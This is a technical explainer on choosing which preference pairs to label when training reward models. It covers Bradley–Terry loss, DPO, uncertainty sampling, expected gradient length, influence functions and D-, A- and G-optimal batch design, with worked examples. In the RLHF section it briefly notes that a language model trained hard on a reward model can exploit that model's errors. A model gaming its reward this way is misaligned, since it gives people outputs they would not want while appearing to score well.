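# Expected model change and influence as criteria for choosing reward model labels

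## Reward models, preference labels and the choice of what to label

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes an AI system's output, usually an answer together with its prompt, and returns a single number meant to predict how highly people would rate that output. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to have qualities that nobody can write down as a formula.

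The scores have to come from human judgments, which take time and money, especially, as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) notes, in fields that need expert labellers. A developer who has a hundred thousand candidate answers but can afford only a thousand expert judgments must choose which answers the experts will see. Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this choice. Many of its selection rules need little computation. Another group of rules ranks candidates by how much a label would change or improve the reward model. These rules need more computation, and it is far from obvious that they produce a better reward model.

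### Learning from comparisons

Asking people for scores directly works badly. A rating of a single answer has no fixed point of reference, so raters must keep their scores consistent themselves (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Comparing two answers is easier than scoring one, and often easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this second advantage as the reason for the move to comparisons. The usual unit of data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of two outputs, usually answers to the same prompt, that a labeller compares. The label records which one is better.

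Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard way to build a reward model. Developers start from an existing language model and add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one score. The model's adjustable numbers, often billions of them, are called its parameters and written θ.

A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to comparisons. Call the score of the first output minus the score of the second the reward gap, d. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a labeller prefers the first output with probability

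p = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

and the second with probability q = 1 − p. A gap of zero gives p = 0.5, a coin toss. A gap of 2 gives p = 0.88, and a gap of −2 gives 0.12. Only the gap matters: adding ten to every score in the dataset would leave every prediction as it was, so a score in isolation means nothing.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the labels. For one preference pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log p if the labeller chose the first output and −log q if the labeller chose the second. For a pair with a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the labeller chooses the output the model scores higher and 2.13 if the labeller chooses the other. Training adjusts θ to make the average loss over all labelled pairs small, which amounts to looking for the parameters that make the labels people gave most probable.

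*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model of this kind. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which yielded between 6 and 36 preference pairs. Pairs from the same prompt contain much of the same information, so the number of labels is a poor measure of how much information a dataset contains. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, that is, fit its training labels at the expense of new ones. They had to process all the pairs from a prompt together to avoid this.

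The labels were also noisy. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. The reward models had similar accuracy, correctly predicting 72.4% of the preferences of labellers who had supplied training data and 69.6% of the preferences of those who had not. A selection rule that assumes every label is correct will overestimate how much a model can learn from a single label.

### From scores to a trained language model

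Once the reward model is trained, developers use it in place of the human judges. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective is usually the average reward minus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the language model closer to the starting model.

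The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. A language model trained hard to score well can learn to give answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes and that no person would like. Errors therefore matter more when they concern answers the language model is likely to produce, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that labels for regions the trained system never visits may be wasted. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers, training a new reward model and then training the language model again.

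Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model. Liu and colleagues set out the derivation. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a language model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref for the same probability in the model at the start. The language model π* that best meets the RLHF objective has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

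Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Now subtract the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both and drops out. The reward gap becomes

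d = β log[π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]

and a developer can put the language model under training in the place of π*, insert this d into the Bradley–Terry loss and train directly on preference pairs. The language model is then its own, implicit reward model: an answer has a high reward if training has made it more probable than it was at the start. A selection rule that works from d and p can therefore serve either method. The two are not interchangeable, though. Liu and colleagues conclude that an explicit reward model can have the advantage where learning from few labels is the main concern, which is exactly the situation in which anyone would bother with active learning.

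### The selection loop

Active learning replaces the single, fixed dataset with a cycle. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write it down for reward models in roughly this form:

1. Obtain labels for a small initial set of preference pairs and train a first reward model on them.
2. Assemble a pool of unlabelled pairs.
3. Score the pool with an acquisition function, a rule that gives a high value to pairs whose labels should be worth having.
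4. Send the highest-scoring batch to the labellers, within the budget for that round.
5. Add the new labels to the old ones, retrain the reward model and go back to step 2.

The candidate pairs can change as the language model changes. *CoAct* (2026) defines a pool that contains only prompts. In each round, the current model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and the acquisition function selects among the resulting pairs.

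A researcher can compare acquisition functions by swapping one for another and keeping everything else fixed. These comparisons are delicate because the first reward model, trained on few labels, produces the scores used to choose the second model's training data. If the first model is poor, the next batch can be poorly chosen too.

### The cheap rules

Random choice is the simplest baseline, and it needs no computation beyond drawing pairs from the pool. It is stronger than it sounds, because a random batch resembles the pool as a whole and is not skewed by the model's own errors. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues survey, many of them on simulated control tasks, rules that measure uncertainty often beat random choice, but in some experiments it was competitive. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) also questions whether such rules have an advantage for current language models, whose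 pretraining has already taught them much of what a preference label could add.

Uncertainty sampling selects the pairs for which p is closest to one half, and it needs only the current reward model's score for each output. Many papers instead rank pairs by entropy, −p log p − q log q, which gives the same ranking when there are two possible labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and so the most informative to label. Shen and colleagues use chess to illustrate why lopsided pairs are less informative, since a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about the strength of either.

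A reward model's prediction can be near one half because the model has had too little relevant training data, in which case a label helps, or because the two answers are about equally good, in which case the label is close to random however much data the model has. Kaufmann and colleagues object to entropy because it measures the expected randomness in the human's answer but not the model's lack of knowledge, so it favours the comparisons that people find hardest to make.

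Another method tries to separate the two cases by measuring disagreement among several models. It trains a handful of reward models on the same labels, for instance from different random starting points, and scores every pair with each of them. If four models all return p = 0.5 for a pair, they all predict a tie. If two return 0.95 and two return 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the predictions conflict, and a label would be evidence against half of the models. The rule selects pairs of the second kind, usually by the variance of the predictions. Older work on classification calls this approach query by committee.

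Diversity rules spread a batch out so that its labels are less redundant. If the most uncertain pair is about tax law, the next twenty may be too, and the later labels will add little. To measure similarity, a diversity rule needs an embedding of each output, which is a vector of a few thousand numbers from inside the model, with similar texts placed near one another. One version, which Shen and colleagues include in their comparison, takes the difference between the two embeddings in each pair and looks for a batch whose differences cover as many directions as possible. It does not use the predicted preferences.

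The last criterion selects the pairs with the largest predicted gap, in either direction. It uses the same scores as uncertainty sampling but makes the opposite choice, so the labels will mostly confirm what the model already predicts. Shen and colleagues defend it by arguing that the reward model will eventually have to pick out very good answers, and that pairs with a large gap tend to contain the answers it rates highest. Labelling those pairs therefore checks the scores that later training will rely on.

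### Choosing by effect on the model

None of these rules computes how training on a label would change the reward model. Computing that requires looking at how training works.

If a reward model had only one parameter, its loss on the labelled pairs could be plotted as a curve against that parameter's value. The curve typically has a valley, and training should end near the bottom. The gradient is the slope of the curve at the current value, which shows which way is downhill and how steep the curve is. With billions of parameters, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and a training step moves all the parameters slightly downhill. A single new label has its own gradient. The larger that gradient is, the more one step on the label shifts the parameters, and a gradient close to zero leaves the model nearly unchanged.

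How far a new label moves the parameters depends on both its gradient and the curvature of the loss on the old labels. The Hessian measures this curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. Where the curvature is high, even a small shift raises the loss on the old labels, so a new label cannot move the parameters far. The same gradient can move them much further where the curvature is low. For a single parameter near the minimum, slope divided by curvature gives a fair estimate of the distance left to travel. For many parameters, the Hessian is a square matrix with one row and one column per parameter, and multiplying the gradient by its inverse replaces the division.

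Among the more computationally intensive rules, expected model change selects the label expected to alter the reward model most, while expected error reduction selects the label expected to most reduce its future mistakes. Both are old ideas in active learning, and *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists them with uncertainty sampling and query by committee as standard strategies. The two rules can select different labels. A careless label on a strange pair may change the model a great deal and make it worse, and a sound label may mainly affect predictions about answers that no user will ever see.

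Such rules take a lot of computation, partly because they must decide whether to request a label before anyone knows what it is. The standard solution is to compute the effect of each possible label and average the two, with p and q as weights. This doubles the computation, and p comes from the same reward model that the label is meant to correct. The weights may therefore be badly wrong early in the loop, when there are few labels.

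The other obstacle is computing the effect of labeling a pair. The direct way would be to add the pair to the training data under one label, retrain, and then do the same under the other label. For a pool of 10,000 pairs, this means 20,000 training runs to choose a single batch, and expected error reduction would also require each retrained model to make predictions on a separate set of pairs. Gradients and Hessians can be used to estimate the effect without retraining, but they take up far more memory than the one number per pair that uncertainty sampling needs. For a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the size OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the gradient for one pair takes up 24 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the full Hessian would have 36 billion billion entries.

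## How each criterion scores a pair of outputs

The three compute-intensive criteria (expected error reduction, expected gradient length and influence) predate reward models for language models. Their original definitions are for examples with class labels, and the formulas for preference pairs follow from them with a little calculus.

### Expected error reduction

The most direct way to value a label is to estimate how much it will lower the model's future error. Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning Through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, based a selection rule for document classification on this idea. They objected that rules that need less computation don't directly optimize the error by which the finished model is judged. Uncertainty sampling often picks outliers whose labels don't help with most of the data, and query by committee can use labels to rule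 out parameter settings that don't affect the error rate.

For a preference pair, write θ₁ for the parameters after retraining with the label "first output wins" and θ₂ for the parameters after retraining with the label "second output wins". The rule computes

expected future error = p·E(θ₁) + q·E(θ₂)

and selects the pair for which this is lowest. E is the retrained model's average error on the other pairs in the pool. Those pairs have no labels either, so Roy and McCallum estimate E from the retrained model's own predictions. If they count mistakes, a prediction of 0.9 contributes an expected error of 0.1. If they use the logarithmic loss, it contributes its entropy, which is 0.33. Either way, a model that has become confidently wrong gets a low estimated error.

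Followed literally, the rule requires 20,000 retrainings and about 200 million predictions to select one pair from a pool of 10,000. If each training run took an hour, one selection would take one machine more than two years. Selecting 1,000 pairs one at a time would take about 19 million runs.

Roy and McCallum call the naive version "hopelessly inefficient" and list ways to speed it up. A faster rule can narrow the candidates beforehand, and a few hundred pool examples are enough to estimate the error. Most of the speedup, however, came from using naive Bayes, a simple text classifier that stores word counts, so retraining on one more document means adding to a few counts. Neural reward models can't be updated this way because they don't store such counts.

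### Expected gradient length

Settles, Craven and Ray (2008), in *Multiple-Instance Active Learning*, avoided retraining altogether. They worked on problems such as finding an object in photographs, where a label says that the object is somewhere in the picture but not which segment shows it. Their learner could pay to have single segments labelled. One of their rules chose the segment whose label would give the largest training gradient, averaged over the two possible labels:

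EGL = o·‖∇E⁺‖ + (1 − o)·‖∇E⁻‖

Here o is the model's probability that the segment shows the object, and ∇E⁺ and ∇E⁻ are the gradients of the training objective after adding the segment with a positive or negative label, respectively. The double bars denote a gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

These gradients are taken over the whole training set, so recomputing them for every candidate would be slow. Settles and Craven (2008) pointed out in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks* that this is unnecessary if training has converged, because the gradient on the old data is then close to zero and the total is approximately the gradient on the new example. The approximation is less exact for a large reward model, because developers often stop its training early to prevent overfitting. The gradient on the old data is then not yet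 close to zero, and the formula measures only what the new label would add to it.

### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions to find out which observations a fitted model depends on. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) deals with linear regression, where a few unusual cases can pull the fit away from the overall relationship. An influence function estimates how deleting a case would change the fit, without refitting the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts the method to modern machine learning and credits its central formula to Cook and Weisberg's (1982) book *Residuals and Influence in Regression*.

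The derivation takes only a few lines. Let R(θ) be the average loss on n labelled examples, θ̂ the parameters that minimize it, and H its Hessian there. Now add a new example z with a small weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves by some amount Δ. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε·∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The gradient of R was zero at θ̂, and over a short distance it grows by curvature times distance, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is about HΔ. In the other term, the shift Δ multiplied by the small ε is negligible. This leaves HΔ + ε·∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore

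Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

One additional example has weight 1/n, and deleting an existing one corresponds to −1/n. To find the effect on some other quantity F, such as the loss on a test example, multiply by the gradient of F:

change in F ≈ −(1/n)·∇Fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The influence formula uses ∇L, the same gradient whose length expected model change measures, but it also accounts for how much the existing data constrain the model, through the inverse Hessian, and for what the developer cares about. Koh and Liang show why the inverse Hessian is needed, using a model that tells handwritten ones from sevens. When they left it out, every training image of a seven appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a seven, and every image of a one appeared to hurt. When they included it, many of the sevens turned out to be harmful.

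The mathematics assumes a smooth, convex loss and a model trained to its minimum. Koh and Liang predicted the effects of deleting a training example from a simple digit-recognition model, and their predictions closely matched the results of retraining. They also tested a small convolutional network that had not converged and whose loss was not convex. After they added a constant to the curvature to keep its inverse stable, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86. This result is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

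### The gradient of a preference label

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the parameters affect the loss on a pair only through the reward gap d. The gradient of the loss is therefore its slope with respect to d, multiplied by the gap gradient g, which is the gradient of d with respect to θ. If the first output wins, the loss is −log p, and its slope works out at −(1 − p), or −q. If the second output wins, the loss is −log q and the slope is p. So the two possible gradients are

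−q·g if the first output wins, and p·g if the second output wins.

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so a label favoring the first output widens the gap and one favoring the second narrows it. Both labels move the parameters along the same line, g. The label determines the direction and, together with p, the distance. For a pair with p = 0.88, the more likely label produces a gradient of length 0.12‖g‖ and the less likely label produces one of length 0.88‖g‖.

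With a linear reward, where the score is a weighted sum of the output's features, g is the difference between the two outputs' features. The Bradley–Terry model is then logistic regression on those differences, so Koh and Liang's formulas for logistic regression apply with g in place of the input. In DPO, g is β times the difference between the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities. The starting model affects p but not g, because its parameters stay fixed.

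Expected gradient length is now one line of algebra:

p·‖q·g‖ + q·‖p·g‖ = 2pq‖g‖

The expression 2pq is the same as the Gini measure, 2o(1 − o), which Settles and colleagues used as their score for plain uncertainty sampling. For preference pairs, expected gradient length is therefore this uncertainty score multiplied by the length of the gap gradient.

Whether the extra factor is worth computing depends on how much ‖g‖ varies across the pool. The factor clearly matters for near-duplicates, for example. Two answers that differ by a comma get almost the same score, so p is close to one half and uncertainty sampling ranks the pair at the top. But their gradients are also almost the same, so g and the expected gradient length are both close to zero, and either label would change the model very little.

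A developer who distrusts p can treat the two labels as equally likely. The average length is then ½·q‖g‖ + ½·p‖g‖, which equals ½‖g‖ because p + q = 1. The score no longer depends on the model's prediction, so a pair whose label the model is nearly certain of scores the same as an uncertain pair with the same ‖g‖.

### Why the signed effects cancel

Influence has a sign, which makes it look more useful than length. It could show whether a label will raise or lower the loss on the pairs that matter. Before the label arrives, however, the model has to average over both outcomes:

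p·(−q·g) + q·(p·g) = 0

The average gradient is zero for every pair, whatever the values of g and p. The influence formula multiplies the gradient by fixed quantities, so the expected first-order influence on any parameter, prediction or test loss is also zero. If a developer ranked the pool by expected influence under the model's own probabilities, the scores would differ only by rounding error.

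The changes cancel because a prediction should already be higher if the model's probabilities imply that the next label will raise it on average. The same cancellation occurs in any model trained on log-probabilities, whatever the number of possible labels.

A usable criterion has to keep the two possible changes from cancelling when they are averaged. Expected gradient length does this by averaging lengths, which cannot cancel. A criterion can also average the size of the influence on a chosen target, such as the reward gap of a pair the developer cares about. If t is the gradient of the target and Σ is H⁻¹/n, the target moves by q·tᵀΣg if the first output wins and by −p·tᵀΣg if the second does, so the average size of the movement is 2pq|tᵀΣg|. Averaging the squares instead gives pq(tᵀΣg)². These two scores can rank a pool differently, because squaring favours pairs with a small chance of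 a very large effect.

Another way to avoid a zero average is to take the label probabilities from a source other than the current model. If the first output will win with probability π, the average gradient becomes (p − π)·g, which is zero only if the model's probability p already equals π. A committee of models, or a second model trained on different data, could supply π. Setting π to one half also gives a nonzero average, but that average is useless because it assumes that every label will pull its pair towards a tie.

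The remaining option is to go to the second order and ask how much more precise the model will become. Σ is useful here because, near the minimum, it also approximates the covariance matrix of the parameters, which records how uncertain each of them is and how their errors go together. The variance of the target is tᵀΣt. A new label adds curvature pq·g gᵀ to the loss, the pair's Fisher information, and this amount is the same whichever output wins, exactly so for a linear reward and on average under the model's own belief for any other. Inverting the enlarged curvature matrix (the Sherman–Morrison formula does this in one step) gives

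fall in variance = pq(tᵀΣg)² / (1 + pq·gᵀΣg)

The numerator is the average squared influence defined above. The denominator corrects for the fact that a very informative label partly cancels its own effect.

This score is closely related to expected error reduction. When an error in the parameters shifts the gap of a target pair by a small δ, the expected logarithmic loss on that pair rises by about ½·pq·δ², where p and q are computed for the target pair. Reducing the variance of the gap therefore reduces the expected loss proportionally. Summing these reductions over many target pairs estimates Roy and McCallum's expected error reduction without retraining.

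### Three pairs, three different choices

The criteria can disagree even for a reward model with only two parameters. Suppose the model scores answers on accuracy and length, with weights θ = (0, 0.5). It has learned to score longer answers higher, but accuracy does not yet affect its scores. The accuracy weight is also much more uncertain, with a variance of 1 compared with 0.1 for the length weight, so Σ = diag(1, 0.1). The developer wants to estimate the accuracy weight more precisely, so the target direction is t = (1, 0).

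The pool holds three pairs. In pair A, the first answer is one unit more accurate and the lengths are equal. In pair B, the answers are equally accurate and the first is four units longer. In pair C, the first answer is six units more accurate and eight units longer.

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap gradient g | (1, 0) | (0, 4) | (6, 8) |
| Reward gap d | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability p | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
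| Length ‖g‖ | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Expected gradient length, 2pq‖g‖ | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| The same with equally likely labels, ½‖g‖ | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Fall in variance of the target | 0.20 | 0 | 0.36 |

Uncertainty sampling picks A, where p is exactly one half. Expected gradient length picks B, whose gap gradient is four times as long as A's, though its uncertainty is less than half as large. Variance reduction picks C. For C, pq is 0.0177, tᵀΣg is 6 and gᵀΣg is 36 + 6.4 = 42.4, so the variance falls by 0.0177 × 36 / (1 + 0.0177 × 42.4) = 0.36. B scores zero on variance reduction because its answers do not differ in accuracy, so a label on it gives no information about the weight on accuracy.

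C is the best pair even though the model predicts its result with 98% confidence. That figure treats the weights as known. Under the model's own Σ, the gap of 4 has a variance of 42.4, or a standard deviation of 6.5, so the true gap could easily be negative. If the weights follow a normal distribution with mean θ and covariance Σ, the probability that the first answer wins, averaged over that distribution, is only about 0.72. An exact calculation with the same distribution gives expected falls in variance of 0.17 for A, 0 for B and 0.44 for C. The approximate formula ranked the pairs correctly and, if anything, underestimated the fall for C.

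The influence estimate does worse on the same pair. If the label for C unexpectedly favors the second answer, the first-order formula predicts that the weight on accuracy will drop by 5.9. Including the curvature that the new label adds reduces the predicted drop to 3.4. Refitting the model, with Σ standing in for the old data, changes the weight by 0.83. The formula assumes that the gradient keeps its initial size throughout the move, but the gradient shrinks as the gap closes. Koh and Liang state explicitly that influence functions depend on the model not changing too much, and a rule that searches for the label with the largest effect will favor cases where this condition fails.

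Expected gradient length also depends on the choice of units. Suppose the developer measures length in units ten times as large. Every length difference is then a tenth as large, the weight on length rises from 0.5 to 5, and the predictions stay the same. But the expected gradient lengths become 0.50 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.21 for C, so the rule now picks A. The fall in variance is unaffected, because Σ changes with the units. In a neural network, the "units" result from the architecture and the training run, so a ranking by raw gradient length partly reflects choices unrelated to human preferences.

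Averaging squared gradient lengths instead of lengths can change which pair scores highest. In the original units, the expected squared gradient length, pq‖g‖², is 0.25 for A, 1.68 for B and 1.77 for C, so C scores slightly higher than B.

### Confident mistakes

The factor pq appears in nearly all of these scores, and it is tiny when the model is confident. At p = 0.99, expected gradient length is 0.02‖g‖, which is sensible if the model is right. But if labellers actually prefer the second output nine times in ten, the true average length is (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99)‖g‖, or 0.89‖g‖. The score is therefore too low by a factor of 45, on the kind of pair where a label would help most. Uncertainty sampling also scores such pairs too low, so the extra computation does not prevent this error.

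Another problem with expected error reduction is that it uses the model's probabilities twice, once to weight the possible labels and once to estimate the error afterwards. Roy and McCallum acknowledge that this may seem counter-intuitive, because their rule favours examples that strongly reinforce the model's existing predictions where it is uncertain. They argue that the most useful labels usually agree with the model's existing predictions for most of the unlabelled examples. This defence is reasonable when the model is mostly right but uncertain. It is weaker in the first rounds of selection, or when the model has learned a false rule, such as a general preference for long answers, and applies it everywhere.

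Naive Bayes tends to give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so they also trained several classifiers on random resamples of the labelled data and averaged the predictions. Where the classifiers disagree, the average is less extreme. Averaging over Σ likewise reduced the probability for pair C from 0.98 to 0.72. Weighting the possible labels by these averaged probabilities gives expected gradient lengths of 0.5 for A, 1.0 for B and 2.9 for C, which moves C from last place to first.

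Such averaging only helps with mistakes that come from a lack of data. If every model in the committee has the same flaw, perhaps because all the labelled pairs came from people who reward length, they will all make the same mistake. Σ is computed from the same labels, so it will not reveal the flaw either. The score ½‖g‖ avoids this problem by ignoring p, but it has a serious drawback. It cannot distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct prediction, and a competent model makes far more of the latter. Mixing some random pairs into each batch is a cruder safeguard that does not depend on how confident any model is.

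### Long gradients from strange text

An output can have an unusual gradient because it contains something the model has yet to learn, or because it is nonsense. For example, if an answer breaks off into repeated symbols, its internal representation may lie far from anything in the training data, and so may differ greatly from that of a normal answer. Settles and Craven warn more generally that expected gradient length can select possible outliers for labeling just because their labels would change the model a great deal.

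The pairwise formula shows when this happens. With a linear reward, scaling g up by some factor without changing its direction increases the reward gap d by the same factor, and pq eventually shrinks faster than ‖g‖ grows. Along any such direction, 2pq‖g‖ peaks at a gap of about 1.5, where p is 0.82, and then falls. A strange output therefore doesn't distort the ranking if the model predicts a large reward gap for its pair. But in directions that barely affect the reward, d stays near zero however long g becomes, so pq stays near 0.25 and the score grows without limit. Directions that no training pair has covered behave this way, and gibberish has many of them. If the two labels are treated as equally likely, the score is ½‖g‖, which increases with length in every direction.

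Dividing by the curvature does not solve the problem on its own. In a direction that the old data never covered, the curvature is low and its inverse is high, so the estimated parameter shift is even larger. Adding a target does help. Pair B had a long gradient but a variance reduction of zero, because its gradient was unrelated to the quantity of interest. A pair of garbled answers should likewise score low if the target pairs consist of normal text.

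Settles and Craven propose a simpler remedy called information density, which multiplies a candidate's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, raised to a power that sets how much similarity counts. A candidate unlike the rest then loses most of its score. The method requires comparing every candidate with every other, but only once. If the pool contains a lot of gibberish, gibberish will look typical. Filtering out broken outputs before any scoring may achieve most of the benefit with very little computation.

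### Change without improvement

A rule that maximizes change assumes that change usually improves the model. *Estimating Optimal Active Learning via Model Retraining Improvement* (2015) instead defines the best selection as the one with the greatest expected reduction in loss. It treats that reduction as a statistical quantity to estimate, and uses it to examine how common rules of thumb select badly. By that standard, the length of a gradient is at best a proxy for the expected reduction in loss.

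Labelling errors are one reason why the proxy fails. A surprising label moves the model furthest, and where the model is accurate, such a label is often wrong. If the model correctly predicts a pair at 0.99 and the labeller makes a mistake one time in ten, more than nine-tenths of the average gradient length comes from labels that contradict the model, and most of those labels are mistakes. Koh and Liang note the same effect in their formula for logistic regression, where examples with a high training loss have more influence, so outliers can dominate the parameters.

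A correct label can also mislead. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. The training data included 24 children, three of whom were readmitted. They removed 20 who were not, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these mistakes, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient, and three of them pushed the prediction the wrong way. Their records were accurate, but the removal had left too few children, and an unrepresentative set, in a part of the data where nothing else constrained the parameters. Selection by expected change tends to choose examples from such parts of the data and may label only a handful there before moving on.

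Criteria based on a target avoid favoring pairs just because they change the model, but they depend on choosing the right target. If the developer in the example had wanted a more precise estimate of the weight on length, pair B would have scored highest, reducing the variance by 0.014, compared with 0.006 for C and zero for A. Roy and McCallum use the pool to represent the examples on which the model will eventually work. This assumption is less justified for a reward model than for a document classifier, because the language model trained with the reward model will write answers that were never in the pool.

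## Choosing many pairs at once with optimal experimental design

Labellers work in parallel and retraining takes time, so a developer usually picks a whole batch of pairs before seeing any of its labels. The simplest way is to score every pair separately and take the highest-scoring ones. This works badly when the pool contains near-duplicates. Pools of generated answers usually do, because a language model often writes almost the same answer twice. Near-duplicate pairs have almost the same gap gradient g and probability p, so they get almost the same score and can fill the batch together.

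Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Its methods are used to choose the set of measurements that will together give an experimenter the most information.

### Two copies of the same pair

Suppose a new reward model scores answers on accuracy and length and hasn't learned either weight yet, so every reward gap is zero and every p is one half. The uncertainty about each weight has a variance of 1. In pair 1, the first answer is four units more accurate and the lengths are equal. Pair 2 is a copy of pair 1. In pair 3, the answers are equally accurate and the first is three units longer. The developer can collect two labels.

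Expected gradient length is 2 for pairs 1 and 2 and 1.5 for pair 3, so ranking by it selects pairs 1 and 2, which are copies of the same comparison. Labeling pair 1 cuts the variance of the accuracy weight from 1 to 0.2. Labeling pair 2 as well cuts it to 0.11 but leaves the variance of the length weight at 1. Labeling pair 3 instead would have cut the length weight's variance to 0.31.

Labelling the copy still helps, because labellers disagree and another opinion averages out some of the noise. But it helps much less than labelling the original, and no score computed for one pair at a time can reflect that. This is true even of the fall in a target's variance, unless the developer updates the covariance matrix after each choice.

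### The information in a set of pairs

A single pair contributes Fisher information of pq·g gᵀ. Contributions from different pairs add up, so a batch contributes

F = p₁q₁·g₁g₁ᵀ + p₂q₂·g₂g₂ᵀ + …

If M₀ is the information the developer has before the batch is labelled, the total afterwards is M = M₀ + F. The inverse of M approximates the covariance matrix of the parameters after labelling. With a linear reward, F doesn't depend on which outputs the labellers prefer, so the developer can compute M before anyone labels the batch.

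In the example, M₀ has an entry of 1 for each weight. Pair 1 and its copy, pair 2, each add 0.25 × 16 = 4 to the entry for accuracy, and pair 3 adds 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 to the entry for length. Choosing pairs 1 and 2 gives entries of 9 for accuracy and 1 for length, while choosing pairs 1 and 3 gives 5 and 3.25.

The determinant turns M into one number. Here it is simply the product of the two entries, 9 for the two copies and 16.25 for the mixed batch. For any batch of two pairs, the determinant grows by the factor

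det M / det M₀ = (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂) − c²

where s = pq·gᵀM₀⁻¹g measures how informative a pair is by itself, and c = √(p₁q₁p₂q₂)·g₁ᵀM₀⁻¹g₂ measures how far the two overlap. For the two copies, s and c are all 4, and the formula gives 5 × 5 − 16 = 9. Pairs 1 and 3 do not overlap, so nothing comes off the product. A high determinant therefore requires pairs that are informative and also different from one another.

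Finding the exact best batch is impractical, because there are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 pairs from 10,000. In practice, one repeatedly adds the pair with the largest pq·gᵀM⁻¹g and updates M. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* that this greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in the logarithm of M's determinant. The guarantee holds because a pair never increases this quantity more when added to a large batch than when added to a smaller part of that batch.

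### D-, A- and G-optimality

A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of M, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the parameters. An A-optimal design minimizes the trace of M⁻¹, which is the sum of the parameters' variances. A G-optimal design minimizes the largest prediction variance over a chosen set of target pairs. The variance for a pair with gap gradient t is tᵀM⁻¹t.

D- and A-optimality concern the parameters, so they belong with expected model change, while G-optimality concerns predictions and is closer to expected error reduction. An average can replace G-optimality's maximum. If F_T is the Fisher information of the target pairs, the trace of F_T M⁻¹, called the Fisher information ratio, is the sum of their gap variances, each weighted by its own pq. According to *Understanding Goal-Oriented Active Learning via Influence Functions* (2019), earlier work showed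 that with many labels this ratio bounds the expected variance of the fitted model's log-probabilities around the true ones. By the ½·pq·δ² rule from the previous section, half the ratio is the approximate expected excess loss on the targets, so minimizing it is a way to apply Roy and McCallum's criterion to a whole batch without retraining.

The two candidate batches from the example compare as follows, with the three pairs of the pool as targets:

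| | Pairs 1 and 2 | Pairs 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected gradient lengths (higher is better) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| D: determinant of M (higher is better) | 9 | 16.25 |
| A: sum of the weights' variances (lower is better) | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| G: largest variance of a reward gap (lower is better) | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Fisher information ratio (lower is better) | 3.14 | 2.29 |

The mixed batch is better by every design criterion. But if the developer cares only about accuracy, say because all future answers will have the same length, then pair 1 is the only target, and the two copies are better by G-optimality because they leave a gap variance of 1.8 instead of 3.2. The mixed batch is still better by D-optimality, which has no target. Shen and colleagues consider the lack of a target an advantage, since nobody has to specify which predictions matter.

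D-optimality also avoids the dependence on units that affects expected gradient length. Changing a feature's units multiplies every batch's determinant by the same factor, so the ranking of batches stays the same. A-optimality does depend on units, because the sum of the weights' variances changes with them.

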